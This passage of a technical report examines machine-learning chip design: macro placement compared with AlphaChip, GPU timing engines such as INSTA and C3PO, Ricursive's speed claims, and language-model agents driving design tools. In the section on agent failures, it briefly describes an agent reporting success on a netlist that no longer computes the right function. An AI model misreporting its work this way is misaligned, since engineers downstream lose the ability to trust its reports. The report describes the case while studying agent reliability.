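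When Jiang and colleagues finished five designs with Cadence's software, MacroAgent's layouts averaged 2.9 percent less wire and 68 percent less total negative slack than those from DREAMPlace's own overlap remover. The model had developed its algorithms on parts of these same five designs, so the timing gain may be smaller on other designs. Results from a separate set of five harder designs are better evidence that the algorithms generalise. MacroAgent removed every overlap in all five, while DREAMPlace failed on three and a method based on simulated annealing failed on one.

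### Comparisons with AlphaChip

The most informative public test of AlphaChip remains the San Diego study, in which AlphaChip, with Google's pre-trained network and eight GPUs, usually lost to Cadence's placer and to simulated annealing. The newer methods were mostly tested against other reinforcement-learning programs, ChiPFormer or MaskPlace. Beating those programs doesn't show that the newer methods would beat AlphaChip, especially Google's internal version on TPU blocks.

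The closest indirect comparison of AlphaChip and MacroAgent uses the BlackParrot design at 45 nm, with the same 220 macros in both studies. AlphaChip's layout needed 33.2 metres of wire in the San Diego test, while MacroAgent's needed 29.8 metres in its own study, or 28.3 after Cadence's software refined the macro positions. But the San Diego group measured more than twice as much power for the design, so the two groups evidently used different settings. Cadence's own placer needed only 23.1 metres in the San Diego test, less than any layout in the MacroAgent study. The gap between AlphaChip and MacroAgent could therefore come from the settings rather than the methods.

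Published results for DREAMPlace differ widely between versions. On the eight contest circuits that Uchendu and colleagues used, published wirelengths for version 4.0 are two to four times those they obtained with version 4.3.0. Li and colleagues tested version 4.0, and routing on their square designs either failed to finish or left more than 30,000 rule violations. With version 4.3.0, all four of Uchendu and colleagues' 45 nm designs were routed without a violation. The designs and floorplans also differed, but part of PlaceReasoner-Beta's large lead over DREAMPlace may come from testing an old version.

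There is no good evidence that AlphaChip still leads on public designs. Among the newer methods, PPAPlace has the strongest case for a team that needs quick results, because it improves timing after full routing and adds less than a minute per layout. Its developers have shown this only on designs for a 45 nm process, which is much older than the processes Ricursive's customers would use for a leading AI chip.

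## Fast timing analysis and the optimisation built on it

PPAPlace predicts a layout's timing with a neural network because calculating it inside an optimiser takes too long. The alternative is to make the calculation itself faster, as Ricursive is trying to do in its inner loop.

The speed of the timing check limits how many designs a system can learn from. Chip companies use PrimeTime, a Synopsys program, for final timing checks. *INSTA* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that PrimeTime needed 68 minutes on 32 processor threads to update the timing of a block with 4 million cells. At that rate, checking the roughly 51,000 layouts in one AlphaChip training run would take more than six years.

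The three prize-winning papers that Ricursive credits to its team all concern timing. RL-CCD uses reinforcement learning to choose which slow paths to fix first, INSTA is a fast timing engine, and C3PO is a placement program with a built-in timing engine. Yi-Chen Lu, the first author of all three, wrote them before joining the company. Lu wrote RL-CCD at Georgia Tech with co-authors from Georgia Tech and Synopsys, and the other two at Nvidia with co-authors who all worked there. The papers are therefore only indirect evidence about Ricursive's software.

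### How static timing analysis works

A signal path starts at one register, passes through some gates and ends at another register, called the endpoint. The clock's tick releases the signal from the first register, and the signal must reach the endpoint shortly before the next tick. This margin before the tick is the endpoint's setup time. The analysis compares two times:

arrival time = clock-to-output delay of the first register + delays of the gates and wires

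required time = clock period − setup time

Slack is the required time minus the arrival time. For example, a path might start at a register with a clock-to-output delay of 50 picoseconds (ps) and pass through gates with delays of 40, 55 and 30 ps, with wire delays included in these figures. The signal arrives after 50 + 40 + 55 + 30 = 175 ps. With a 200 ps clock and a setup time of 20 ps, it must arrive by 180 ps, so the slack is 5 ps. If the router makes one wire longer and adds 10 ps of delay, the signal arrives at 185 ps and the slack falls to −5 ps, so the path violates its timing even though its delay grew by less than 6 percent.

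Slowing the clock to a 205 ps period would fix this violation, but not a hold violation, in which new data arrives so early that it overwrites the old data before the endpoint has stored it. Zero to ASIC Course's *STA* (2020), a glossary entry for beginners, warns that a chip with a hold violation fails at any clock speed.

In a real circuit most gates have several inputs, and a gate's output is ready only when the slowest signal has come through:

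arrival at output = the largest value of (arrival at an input + delay from that input to the output)

Suppose signals reach a gate's two inputs at 90 and 100 ps, and the gate takes 35 ps to respond to the first input and 20 ps to respond to the second. The first input determines the output's arrival time, 125 ps, even though its signal arrives earlier.

This rule lets a program avoid listing every path. A circuit with 30 layers of two gates, in which each gate feeds both gates in the next layer, has about a billion paths but only 60 gates. The program works through the layers once, keeping the latest arrival time at each gate, and then calculates the slack at every endpoint.

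Engineers summarise the results in two numbers. Worst negative slack is the lowest slack at any endpoint, and total negative slack is the sum of the slacks at all failing endpoints. If five endpoints have slacks of 12, 5, −3, −10 and −30 ps, the worst negative slack is −30 ps and the total is −43 ps. A layout with a hundred endpoints at −12 ps has a better worst negative slack, at −12 ps, but its total is −1,200 ps and it would probably need more repair work.

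### RL-CCD: choosing which paths to fix with the clock

A design tool can repair a slow path by speeding up its logic, for example with stronger gates. It can also delay the clock signal to the path's endpoint, which gives the data more time to arrive. Engineers call this delay useful skew. If the path with −5 ps of slack gets an extra 8 ps, its slack rises to 3 ps. But the endpoint is also the start of the next path, which now starts 8 ps later and loses 8 ps of slack.

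Commercial tools combine clock and logic repairs. In *RL-CCD*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that the tools do this badly because they don't distinguish endpoints that are easier to fix with the clock from those easier to fix in the logic. The researchers added a reinforcement learning system to Synopsys' IC Compiler II to choose which endpoints the clock step should favour.

The system selects one failing endpoint at a time. After each choice, it rules out any endpoint that shares more than 30 percent of its upstream gates with the chosen one, because the tool can go back and forth between closely linked endpoints when it adjusts their clocks. It continues until it has chosen or ruled out every failing endpoint. Then it makes the chosen endpoints look as late as the worst one in the design, so the commercial tool gives them more clock time than they need. Next, it removes this false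 lateness and lets the tool make its usual logic repairs. The total negative slack at the end is the reward.

In this system, a graph neural network processes the circuit, much as Edge-GNN does in AlphaChip. It represents each endpoint as 16 numbers calculated from features of the endpoint and its upstream gates, such as position, power and slack. A second network records the earlier choices, and a third uses both outputs to calculate a probability for each remaining endpoint.

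Lu and colleagues tested RL-CCD on 19 industrial designs for 5 to 12 nm processes, with between 84,000 and 1.3 million cells. Compared with the commercial tool's ordinary run, total negative slack fell by 24 percent on average, with reductions ranging from 3.6 to 64.4 percent. The number of failing endpoints fell by 19 percent, and power hardly changed. On one block of 180,000 cells, prioritising just 74 endpoints reduced total negative slack by 29 percent. The slowest path benefited less, with its slack improving on seven designs, worsening on four and staying the same on eight.

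The method won a best-paper award at the Design Automation Conference. Synopsys attributes the paper to six months of joint research with Georgia Tech.

Every trial requires a complete run of the placement optimiser, and training took 7 to 47 times as long as an ordinary run. If an ordinary run takes six hours, the slowest case would take almost 12 days. Lu and colleagues shortened training on one design by reusing a graph network trained on other designs made in the same process. Training then took 27 rounds instead of 47 and ended with a total negative slack of −14.05 nanoseconds, compared with −13.71 when training from scratch and −19.01 with the ordinary tool. This is some evidence that learning carries over between designs, but it comes from only one design.

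The comparison gives the commercial tool one attempt per design but gives RL-CCD many. A fairer test would also choose endpoints at random as many times as RL-CCD does, to show how much of the gain comes from learning. The results stop at the end of placement, before routing, because Lu and colleagues expected a full run on their designs to take weeks.

A faster timing engine would shorten only the part of each trial that the optimiser spends on timing checks. The rest goes to resizing, moving and rebuilding the logic.

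### INSTA: copying the delays and adding them up faster

A timing analysis program first calculates the delay of every gate and wire using detailed electrical models, then adds the delays along the circuit to find when signals arrive. Earlier GPU engines did both steps with simplified models, and their results differed too much from those of commercial tools for industrial use. INSTA instead copies the delays from PrimeTime and only does the addition. Copying takes about 10 minutes for designs with millions of gates.

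A GPU is well suited to the addition because it can do thousands of small calculations at once. INSTA sorts the pins (the points where wires meet gates) into levels, so that the arrival times on one level depend only on earlier levels. It then processes all the pins on a level in parallel. The largest block in the tests had 15 million pins but only about 140 levels, so analysing it took hardly longer than analysing blocks half its size.

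The arithmetic is a little more complicated than in the example above, because no two copies of a gate are exactly alike. INSTA gives each delay a mean and a standard deviation and uses a cautious estimate of the total:

arrival = sum of the means + 3 × √(sum of the squared standard deviations)

Two gates with delays of 40 ± 3 ps and 55 ± 4 ps have a combined mean of 95 ps and a standard deviation of 5 ps, so the estimate, taken three standard deviations above the mean, is 110 ps. Adding the worst case for each gate would give 116 ps, but both gates are unlikely to be exceptionally slow at once.

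The two registers at the ends of a path usually share part of the wiring that delivers the clock. To be safe, the analysis assumes that the clock arrives late at the first register and early at the second, but the shared wiring can't be both slow and fast. PrimeTime also corrects for this excess caution, by an amount that depends on where the signal started, so the latest signal before the correction may not be the most critical one afterwards. INSTA therefore keeps the K latest signals at each pin, all from different starting registers. A larger K improves accuracy but takes longer.

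Lu and colleagues compared INSTA with PrimeTime on five Nvidia blocks designed for a commercial 3 nm process. The table shows the results for the largest block and for a smaller one before and after a program resized its gates in 32 rounds.

| Test | Correlation of slacks | Worst error at an endpoint | INSTA's run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest block, K = 1 | 0.999624 | 48 ps | 0.1 seconds |
| Largest block, K = 32 | 0.99994 | 17 ps | 0.39 seconds |
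| Largest block, K = 128 | 0.999992 | 4 ps | 1.2 seconds |
| Smaller block, before resizing | 0.999999 | 3 ps | – |
| Smaller block, after resizing | 0.999980 | 59 ps | – |

PrimeTime took 68 minutes on the largest block, more than 10,000 times INSTA's 0.39 seconds. But Lu and colleagues give PrimeTime's time only for reference, because PrimeTime also calculated the delays that INSTA copied.

The resizing test is a better guide to the time a design team would save. After each round of resizing, INSTA took rough new delays for the resized gates from a fast PrimeTime command and updated the timing of the whole block. Including the time taken by that command, it was 25 times faster than PrimeTime's own method for updating a changed design, and 14 times faster than an in-house tool. The worst error grew from 3 to 59 ps because the rough delays gradually diverged from the accurate ones.

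### Why a differentiable engine is more useful

An ordinary timing tool shows that a path is late but not how much each cell contributes to the block's total lateness. Measuring this by slowing each of 4 million cells in turn and repeating a 0.39-second analysis would take 18 days. Because INSTA is differentiable, it can calculate every cell's effect in one backward pass through the circuit, the same procedure used to train neural networks.

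Like PPAPlace, INSTA replaces the maximum with a smooth version during optimisation. This divides the responsibility among the inputs:

share of signal i = e^((Aᵢ − M)/τ) ÷ sum of e^((Aⱼ − M)/τ) over all inputs

Here A is a signal's arrival time, M is the latest arrival and τ controls the smoothing. If three signals arrive at 180, 179 and 170 ps and τ is 1 ps, their shares are 73, 27 and almost 0 percent. With an exact maximum, an optimiser could speed up the first signal by several picoseconds but reduce the latest arrival time by only 1 ps, because the signal at 179 ps would then be the last to arrive.

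Lu and colleagues used the sensitivities to resize gates on four small public circuits, in the academic 7 nm process that the San Diego group also used. They advertise up to 15 percent less total negative slack than PrimeTime's own optimiser, but that figure comes from an encryption circuit that PrimeTime had made worse. INSTA reduced this circuit's original total by 8 percent and the other three by about 3 percent, so most of the violations remained. But it changed 35 to 68 percent fewer cells than PrimeTime, which leaves less of the layout to repair. In the related *LEGO-Size* project, Lu, Kunal and colleagues (2025) used a differentiable engine to refine gate sizes suggested by a language model.

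The gains in placement were larger. On eight contest circuits, placements from a version of DREAMPlace guided by INSTA's sensitivities had 25 percent less total negative slack on average than those from DREAMPlace 4.0, with 5.5 percent less estimated wire length. DREAMPlace 4.0 gives every connection on a net the same weight, whereas the INSTA-guided version can pull together just the two pins whose distance is delaying a critical signal. These measurements were taken before routing, so detours in the routed wires could remove some of the gain.

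This experiment also shows that a fast engine may save little time if the steps around it are slow. On the largest circuit, INSTA added up the delays in 0.1 seconds, but an open-source timing program took 28 seconds to prepare them, and transferring the data took 14 more. Eliminating INSTA's 0.1 seconds would have shortened the update by only about 0.2 percent.

### C3PO: a placer with its own timing engine

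*C3PO* (Lu, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) removed that bottleneck by calculating the delays on the GPU too. It is based on DREAMPlace but optimises timing and congestion as well as wirelength and crowding, and it calculates how moving each component would affect them. The paper won a best-paper award at the Asia and South Pacific Design Automation Conference.

In each timing update, C3PO sketches a short tree of wires for every net and estimates the delays with the Elmore model, a standard approximation. The model adds up, for each piece of wire on the way to a pin,

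resistance of the piece × all the capacitance beyond it

Suppose a signal passes through two pieces of wire with a resistance of 100 ohms each, with 10 femtofarads of capacitance at the joint and 20 at the end. Current through the first piece charges both capacitances, so that piece contributes 100 ohms × 30 femtofarads = 3 picoseconds. The second piece charges only the capacitance at the end and contributes 100 ohms × 20 femtofarads = 2 picoseconds, for a total of 5 picoseconds. A longer wire has more resistance and more capacitance, so delay grows faster than length. The formula also lets C3PO calculate how much the delay changes when any component moves slightly.

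C3PO looks up gate delays in the factory's tables, which list them by load and input signal, and fits a simple surface through the four nearest entries. Within the table, this surface is the same as the interpolation other academic placers use, so any advantage must come from loads outside the table. Lu and colleagues say such loads are common early in placement, when components may still be far apart.

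C3PO estimates congestion by spreading each net's wires evenly over the box around its pins. It then has to decide how much weight timing and congestion should get relative to wirelength and crowding, and it recalculates the weights at every step. For a single extra goal, the formula reduces to

weight = (λβ − g₀·g₁) ÷ (|g₁|² + λ)

where g₀ is the slope of the main goals, g₁ is the slope of the extra goal, β is a preset weight and λ sets how closely the result follows it. With β, λ and the length of g₁ all equal to 1, the weight is 0.75 if the slopes partly oppose each other (g₀·g₁ = −0.5) and 0.25 if they partly agree (g₀·g₁ = 0.5). Timing gets more weight when reducing wirelength would harm it, and less when the two already improve together. The aim is to spare engineers from tuning the weights for every design, a problem that also affected AlphaChip.

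On MemPool and two versions of Ariane, C3PO had better timing and lower estimated congestion than the three academic methods Lu and colleagues compared it with, including INSTA's placement method. C3PO took 4 to 6 seconds per timing update, compared with 21 to 36 seconds for INSTA's method. A 2022 engine that also runs entirely on a GPU was slightly faster than C3PO.

Lu and colleagues then replaced the placement step in a leading commercial tool, which they do not name, with C3PO. The same commercial software finished both sets of layouts, including the routing. All eight designs used the academic 7 nm process.

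| Design | Cells | Change in routed wire | Total negative slack, commercial placer (ns) | Total negative slack, C3PO (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 133 macros | 117,000 | −8% | −0.009 | −0.004 |
| Ariane, 136 macros | 113,000 | −8% | −0.035 | −0.101 |
| MemPool | 162,000 | −4% | −12,200 | −12,400 |
| Memory controller | 6,100 | −7% | −79.1 | −77.3 |
| Encryption circuit (AES) | 12,500 | −3% | −27.2 | −26.5 |
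| Serial bus controller | 663 | −4% | −4.83 | −3.94 |
| Floating-point unit | 28,500 | −15% | −28.1 | −27.7 |
| Encryption circuit (DES) | 4,100 | −4% | −6.21 | −5.24 |

C3PO produced shorter wires than the commercial placer every time and matched it on timing. The lengths in the paper give a saving of 15 percent for the floating-point unit, although the paper's headline figure is 16.7 percent. Total negative slack improved on six designs and worsened on two, mostly by small amounts. The Ariane layouts almost met their timing with either placer, and MemPool missed it by a wide margin with both.

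The shorter wires saved less power than readers might expect from the headline figures. On Ariane with 136 macros, C3PO reduced switching power, the part used to charge wires and gate inputs, by 8.7 percent. But power used inside the cells was more than ten times as large and hardly changed, so the sum of the two fell by only 1.2 percent. The floating-point unit was an exception, with a drop of about 24 percent.

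The designs are also much smaller than the blocks in the INSTA tests, which had 2 to 4 million cells. Lu and colleagues note that commercial placers struggle with designs that contain as many macros as Ariane, so the comparison may overstate C3PO's advantage on that design. C3PO placed components 10 to 30 times faster than the commercial tool, but the whole flow took a similar time because the other steps took as long as before.

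### Ricursive's speed figures

Ricursive described its own timing engine at AI Ascent, an event Sequoia Capital held in San Francisco on April 20, 2026, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). Sequoia published the talk on May 6. Summaries of the talk describe the engine as both "over 1000x" and "100,000x" faster, with a correlation above 0.999. It is unclear which comparison each speedup describes, and the two are too far apart to be estimates of the same measurement.

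INSTA's speedup over PrimeTime depends on what is measured. INSTA was 25 times faster at updating a changed design. Dividing PrimeTime's 68 minutes for a full analysis by INSTA's run time gives about 10,000 with K = 32 and about 41,000 with K = 1. Both of these ratios leave out the delay calculation, and the K = 1 ratio also leaves out most of the clock correction.

On the block that took PrimeTime 68 minutes, an engine 1,000 times faster would take about 4 seconds, and one 100,000 times faster would take 0.04 seconds. Four seconds is believable for an engine that calculates its own delays, since C3PO takes about as long on much smaller designs. But INSTA, at its fastest setting, takes more than twice as long as 0.04 seconds just to add up the delays. The 100,000-fold figure may therefore refer to adding up delays supplied by another tool, or to a slower baseline. This is a guess based on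 published engines, and Ricursive may have found a better method or used more GPUs.

Other groups have fast engines too. *HeteroSTA* (2025) describes one that runs on both CPUs and GPUs, calculates its own delays and reads the file formats that commercial tools use. In *Warp-STAR*, Huang and Hung (2026) report a 2.4-fold speed-up over earlier GPU engines from dividing the work more evenly among the GPU's threads. A placer built with their engine ran 1.7 times as fast as earlier placers. The start-up Partcl advertises timing analysis that is 700 times faster. A fast engine is therefore unlikely to give Ricursive a lasting advantage unless it is also more accurate than these or much better connected to the rest of the company's system.

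### What a high correlation leaves open

Correlation measures whether two sets of slacks rise and fall together across all the endpoints, and most endpoints in a block are not close to failing. Suppose a block has 100,000 endpoints whose slacks have a standard deviation of 100 ps, and an engine calculates every slack correctly except for ten, which are off by 59 ps. The correlation is still about 0.99998. If those ten endpoints are on the slowest paths, the errors affect the paths that determine whether the chip works. A 59 ps error would be nearly 12 times the margin on the example path, which has 5 ps of slack.

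Correlation is also unaffected by a constant error. If an engine overestimates every slack by 20 ps, its values correlate perfectly with the correct ones, but it will pass many paths that fail. Ricursive's figure of "above 0.999" would be consistent with INSTA's K = 1 result, in which the average error was 0.02 ps but the worst was 48 ps. To judge an engine, a design team would need the worst error, the errors among the failing paths, and the number of failing paths that the engine passes.

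Small errors also matter more when a program searches through many designs, because it tends to choose those whose slack the engine overestimates. If 1,000 layouts have equally good timing and the engine's errors in worst slack vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 ps, the layout with the best score will look about 16 ps better than it is. This gap grows with the number of trials, so a system that learns from a fast engine has to recheck its best candidates with a slower, more accurate one.

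Sign-off tools also analyse effects that a fast engine may leave out. INSTA works through the circuit gate by gate and combines the worst conditions at each one, even if no single signal experiences them all, which can make a path look slower than it is. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *A GPU-Accelerated Framework for Path-Based Timing Analysis* that following critical paths individually removes this error but takes a long time. Without that step, engineers may enlarge gates that were already fast enough. PrimeTime also checks signal integrity, including interference between neighbouring wires, according to Synopsys' *The Golden Signoff Solution*.

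A chip also has to work at different temperatures and voltages, and Synopsys' *Realize Up to 5x Faster Timing Signoff with FlexEDA* refers to hundreds of timing scenarios, each with different delays. At 10 minutes per scenario, copying the delays for 200 scenarios into INSTA would take 33 hours on one machine, on top of the time PrimeTime needs to calculate them.

Whole chips are also far larger than the blocks in these tests. Synopsys' *STA Strategies for Fast and Efficient Signoff Performance for Multi-Billion Instance Designs* describes an Nvidia design with a billion components. Doubling the processor cores from 32 to 64 made PrimeTime just over 1.4 times faster on that design. INSTA used 21 gigabytes of GPU memory for 4 million cells with K = 32. If memory use grows in proportion, a billion cells would need more than 5 terabytes, over 50 times the capacity of the GPU in the tests. Engineers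 could divide the chip among many GPUs, but they would have to pass signals between the parts without losing accuracy.

Lu and colleagues suggest copying fresh delays from PrimeTime whenever INSTA's errors become too large. This works well for a designer who makes a few hundred changes to one layout, since the copying takes only about 10 minutes once PrimeTime has calculated the delays. It is less practical for a system that tries thousands of floorplans, because every new floorplan changes most of the wires and PrimeTime would have to recalculate their delays. For that kind of search, Ricursive needs an engine that calculates accurate delays itself, as C3PO is meant to do. The C3PO paper reports the quality of the finished layouts but not how closely the engine's slacks match PrimeTime's.

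## Language-model agents that run chip design tools

A fast timing engine shortens the wait for a result, but an engineer still has to interpret the result and choose the next change. In 2026 several research groups gave that job to agents, which are programs in which a language model issues commands to a design tool. The agent reads the tool's reports, picks a change, runs the tool, measures the result, keeps or undoes the change, and repeats. Ricursive's outer loop needs the same cycle, using the company's own fast tools.

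### One round of repairs

*Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to engineering change orders, which are small repairs to a layout whose wires are already in place. Its agents can resize gates, add or remove amplifying cells, and swap a cell for a version with a different threshold voltage, the voltage at which its transistors switch on. A lower threshold makes a cell faster but lets more current leak through it.

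The user states the goal in ordinary English. In the main tests the goal was to bring the worst slack to zero or better, and then to minimise

area ÷ original area + power ÷ original power

One of the test designs was an encryption circuit with a clock period of 550 ps and a worst slack of −58 ps. A round starts when an agent called the scheduler reads the reports and summarises the problem, in this case a violation of about a tenth of the clock period. It then looks for advice in a library that the researchers compiled from papers, tool manuals and engineers' experience. Each entry describes a series of situations and what an expert would do in each. A text encoder turns the summary and every entry into lists of numbers, x and p, and the program retrieves the entries with the highest

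similarity = (x · p) ÷ (|x| × |p|)

This equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common.

One entry recommends an aggressive timing repair, then a gentler one, then power savings, then another timing repair, because saving power can slow some paths again. A scheduler following it would start with timing. A second agent, the executor, checks the manual for legal options and writes the command. Synopsys' PrimeECO program applies the command and produces new reports. If the reports show that the larger gates fixed most of the slow paths but raised power by 2 percent, the scheduler can turn to power next.

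The round ends after about ten commands. The system then returns to the original layout and begins a new round, up to ten in all, rather than undoing individual bad commands. Between rounds, a third agent studies the rounds on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other round matches or beats on timing, power and area together. If two rounds both meet the clock target but one uses less power and area, the other drops out. A round that misses the target by 5 ps stays if it uses the least power. The agent uses the surviving rounds to write advice on which order of objectives worked and which options had no effect. The final encryption circuit met its clock target with 1.3 percent less area and 1.0 percent less power than the original.

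### Results against an engineer and reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues tested eight designs in the academic 7 nm process, including Ariane, part of MemPool and two parts of NVDLA, Nvidia's open AI accelerator. They compared the agents with an experienced engineer, who, like the agents, had ten rounds of ten commands, and with two reinforcement-learning programs, A3C and PPO. The learning programs had 50 rounds but received only numerical results. The slack figures are averages over the eight designs, and the worst slack counts as zero when a design meets its target.

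| | Original | A3C | PPO | Engineer | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs that met timing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Total negative slack (ns) | −370 | −40.4 | −196 | −1.88 | −0.84 |
| Worst negative slack (ps) | −218 | −109 | −71 | −24 | −18 |
| Area, relative to original | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Power, relative to original | 100% | 101.1% | 100.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Run time (hours) | – | 15.4 | 17.5 | – | 3.5 |

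The agents roughly matched the engineer, and the language model, GPT-5 mini, cost an average of $1.25 per design. PPO failed badly on MemPool, which widened the agents' average lead over it. On the other seven designs, PPO averaged −1.5 ns of total negative slack, compared with −1.0 ns for the agents.

The agents also had expert advice that the learning programs lacked. When the researchers removed both the library and the reflection between rounds, average total negative slack worsened from −0.84 to −19.7 ns. Removing only one left it between −1.5 and −1.9 ns, and switching to a different language model had a similarly small effect. Much of the gain therefore came from written expertise and from learning across rounds. The layouts also had no clock tree, so a finished chip would have somewhat different timing.

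### Where agents fail in physical design

Language models' best-documented weakness in this work is getting the tools' commands slightly wrong. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 353 physical design tasks. For three of the models, the table gives the share of tasks each got right on the first attempt, or its average score where the answer was free text.

| Task | Number | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-Chat |
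|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Diagnosing the cause of a problem | 21 | 73% | 76% | 49% |
| Reading tool reports | 11 | 75% | 64% | – |
| Scripts that check a netlist against its RTL | 22 | 82% | 73% | 41% |
| Scripts for late repairs | 10 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Layout scripts, Synopsys | 88 | 45% | 34% | 34% |
| Layout scripts, Cadence | 90 | 42% | 37% | 26% |

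GPT-5.5 failed 52 of the 90 Cadence tasks. In 48 of these, it had roughly the right commands but got an option, a value or a step wrong. For example, one model wrote "-report_dir" when the correct option was "-outDir". An agent could correct many such mistakes by running the tool, reading the error message and trying again, so these scores understate what the models can do as agents. AI companies have released stronger models since the test.

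In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 did about equally well at reading reports and diagnosing problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better at diagnosis. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that models are much better at reading reports than at diagnosing problems.

The researchers also built a team of agents that uses commercial tools to take a netlist through the whole layout flow for a 28 nm process. Engineers gave the agents "skill packs" containing working scripts, tuning advice and guides to common faults. Using GPT-5 mini, the agents finished six of ten designs with no timing or manufacturing-rule violations. The three largest designs ended with 19, 85 and 125 manufacturing-rule violations. The only design to miss its clock target was a serial controller with 368 cells, so size was not the only difficulty. Some clock targets were easy to meet. The Ethernet controller had a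 10-nanosecond clock and finished with 5.5 nanoseconds to spare.

Without the skill packs, the agents failed in the first stages. When they could search the tool manuals instead, most designs still stopped after two stages. The group's later system shows a similar effect. In *OpenLayout*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18.9 percent of their tasks alone and 84.4 percent inside a platform with agents and skill packs. The same group wrote the skill packs and the tests, so part of the gain may come from shared conventions. Even so, such a large gain suggests that the models mainly lack practical knowledge of the tools, which people can write down.

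Mistakes in passing work between stages are harder to notice than wrong commands. In *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 agent systems and examined what each passes to the next tool or engineer. An agent might report success after producing a smaller netlist that no longer computes the same function. Or it might pass on a correct netlist with outdated timing constraints or the wrong version of the cell library. The next tool may then fail, or run normally and produce a layout that meets the wrong target. Liu and colleagues therefore want every transfer to include a record of versions and dependencies, and they count a task as finished only when the next tool or engineer has accepted the result.

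Only 16 of the 115 systems turn the output of one design stage into the input of a later one. Another 36 work within a single stage, and 63 start from material made by people, such as a written specification. There is therefore the least evidence for the work Goldie most wants to automate, in which a timing problem in the layout leads to a change in the RTL.

### Writing and verifying RTL

RTL suits language models better than layout does, because it is text and a simulator can run it. An agent writes or edits the code, compiles it, simulates it, and uses any errors to revise it. Compiling shows only that the code is well formed, so a counter that wraps around to 0 when it should stop at 10 will still compile.

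Finding the faulty code is often the first obstacle to fixing a bug. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes BluesFL, which traces how instructions pass through a processor and narrows the search to a few blocks of code before a language model looks for the fault. On a processor core with 19,000 lines of RTL, the first location it suggested was correct for 24 bugs, compared with seven for the previous best method. BluesFL cost an average of 26 cents per bug.

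Repair is less reliable. Stitch, another system in the survey, fixes circuits that break the rules for exchanging data with other parts of the chip. It starts from the broken rule and a record of the signals that led up to the failure. On 100 violations in 11 circuits, its success rate rose from 19 percent to 61 percent after five attempts. Engineers would still have had to fix the other 39, which an independent check can identify.

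Agents can also write the tests. A simulator reports which situations the existing tests have not exercised, and the model writes inputs to reach them. The number of new systems that produce tests and other verification material rose from five in 2024 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026. But a model that misreads the specification can make the same mistake in both the design and the test. For example, it may write a counter that wraps around when it shouldn't and a test that checks for wrapping, and the test will pass. High coverage doesn't reveal this error. The team needs an independent reference, such as a trusted older design or properties that an engineer has written.

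This matters for the savings Ricursive promises because verification takes about half of project time. An agent that writes RTL in minutes saves little time if engineers have to check its tests as carefully as they would have checked the code.

### The case for a hybrid system

In the Sequoia Capital interview, the investor Sonya Huang asked why language models wouldn't become good at chip design on their own, as they had at programming. Mirhoseini cited optimisation over huge graphs, for which Ricursive is building separate modules, and said that language models are "not going to be sufficient for all of this".

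She also said that she and Goldie are "true believers in the bitter lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Building a separate module for each stage is compatible with this argument if the modules themselves learn from data, as AlphaChip does, although it looks like the kind of engineering Sutton warned against.

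The size of the graphs supports Mirhoseini's point. The layout agents in *PDAGENT-BENCH* used 1.62 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on a design with 1.48 million cells. At about one token per cell, the model could not have examined the cells individually. It read summaries, and Cadence's software did the detailed calculations.

*TAPCO-G* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test, using a system that improves timing and power after placement. A language model changes the optimiser's settings and, when progress stalls, rewrites parts of its code. The optimiser uses a graph calculation to estimate the effect of replacing one cell with another. For example, if a stronger gate is 8 ps faster but its larger input slows the gate before it by 3 ps, the path gains 5 ps. If a parallel path originally arrived only 2 ps before this one, the endpoint gains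 just 2 ps, and if the endpoint already had positive slack, the change does not improve total negative slack.

The optimiser tries promising replacements in batches. If a batch makes the design worse, the optimiser undoes it, splits it in half and tries each half. If one replacement in a batch of 64 is harmful, the optimiser can find it and keep the other 63 in 13 trials.

In 77 trials of single replacements, the graph calculation correctly predicted whether the change would help in 73, compared with 60 for a simple local estimate. The full system produced valid layouts for all eight test designs, while the group's earlier system, which had no graph calculation, did so for four. On those four, the full system's average score was 49.0, compared with 27.3 for the earlier system.

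But the graph calculation accounts for less of that rise than the comparison suggests. When Tang and colleagues switched individual parts of it on and off under matched conditions, the largest gain was 1.16 points. Those tests began from well-optimised layouts, which left less to gain, but other changes between the two versions probably mattered too. Power savings also count heavily in the score. On the encryption circuit, they contributed 64 of the 65 points. None of the eight final designs met its timing target.

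Results from a different kind of chip weaken the case for choosing language models over specialised methods. In *LATCH*, Gu, Youngman and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven language models try to speed up 16 designs for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that users can rewire after manufacture. The models worked with three levels of freedom. When they chose from nine recipes written by engineers, 98 percent of attempts produced a working design. This fell to 71 percent when they issued tool commands directly and to 18 percent when they built their own procedures. Successful attempts using direct commands had a median speed gain of 3.4 percent, hardly better than the 3.2 percent from recipes.

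In longer runs with the recipes, the best type of agent raised clock speed by an average of 20.3 percent. A simple formula fitted to earlier results, without a language model, raised it by 19.9 percent. The agents improved nearly all of the eight unfamiliar designs that the researchers had held back, whereas the formula gave no improvement on five of them. The average gains on those eight were still fairly close, at 11.9 percent for the agents and 9.7 percent for the formula.

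Both studies that measured time support Ricursive's emphasis on fast tools. Tool runs and diagnostics took 91 to 92 percent of the working time in Gu and colleagues' longer runs, while the language models took 5 to 7 percent. In the NVDLA example from *Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect*, the design tool took 74 percent of the time, so making it instant would have cut the run to about a quarter of its length. Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI for Systems*, found the same bottleneck across more than 275 papers on software, computer architecture and chip design, with models now proposing changes faster than the available tools can evaluate them.

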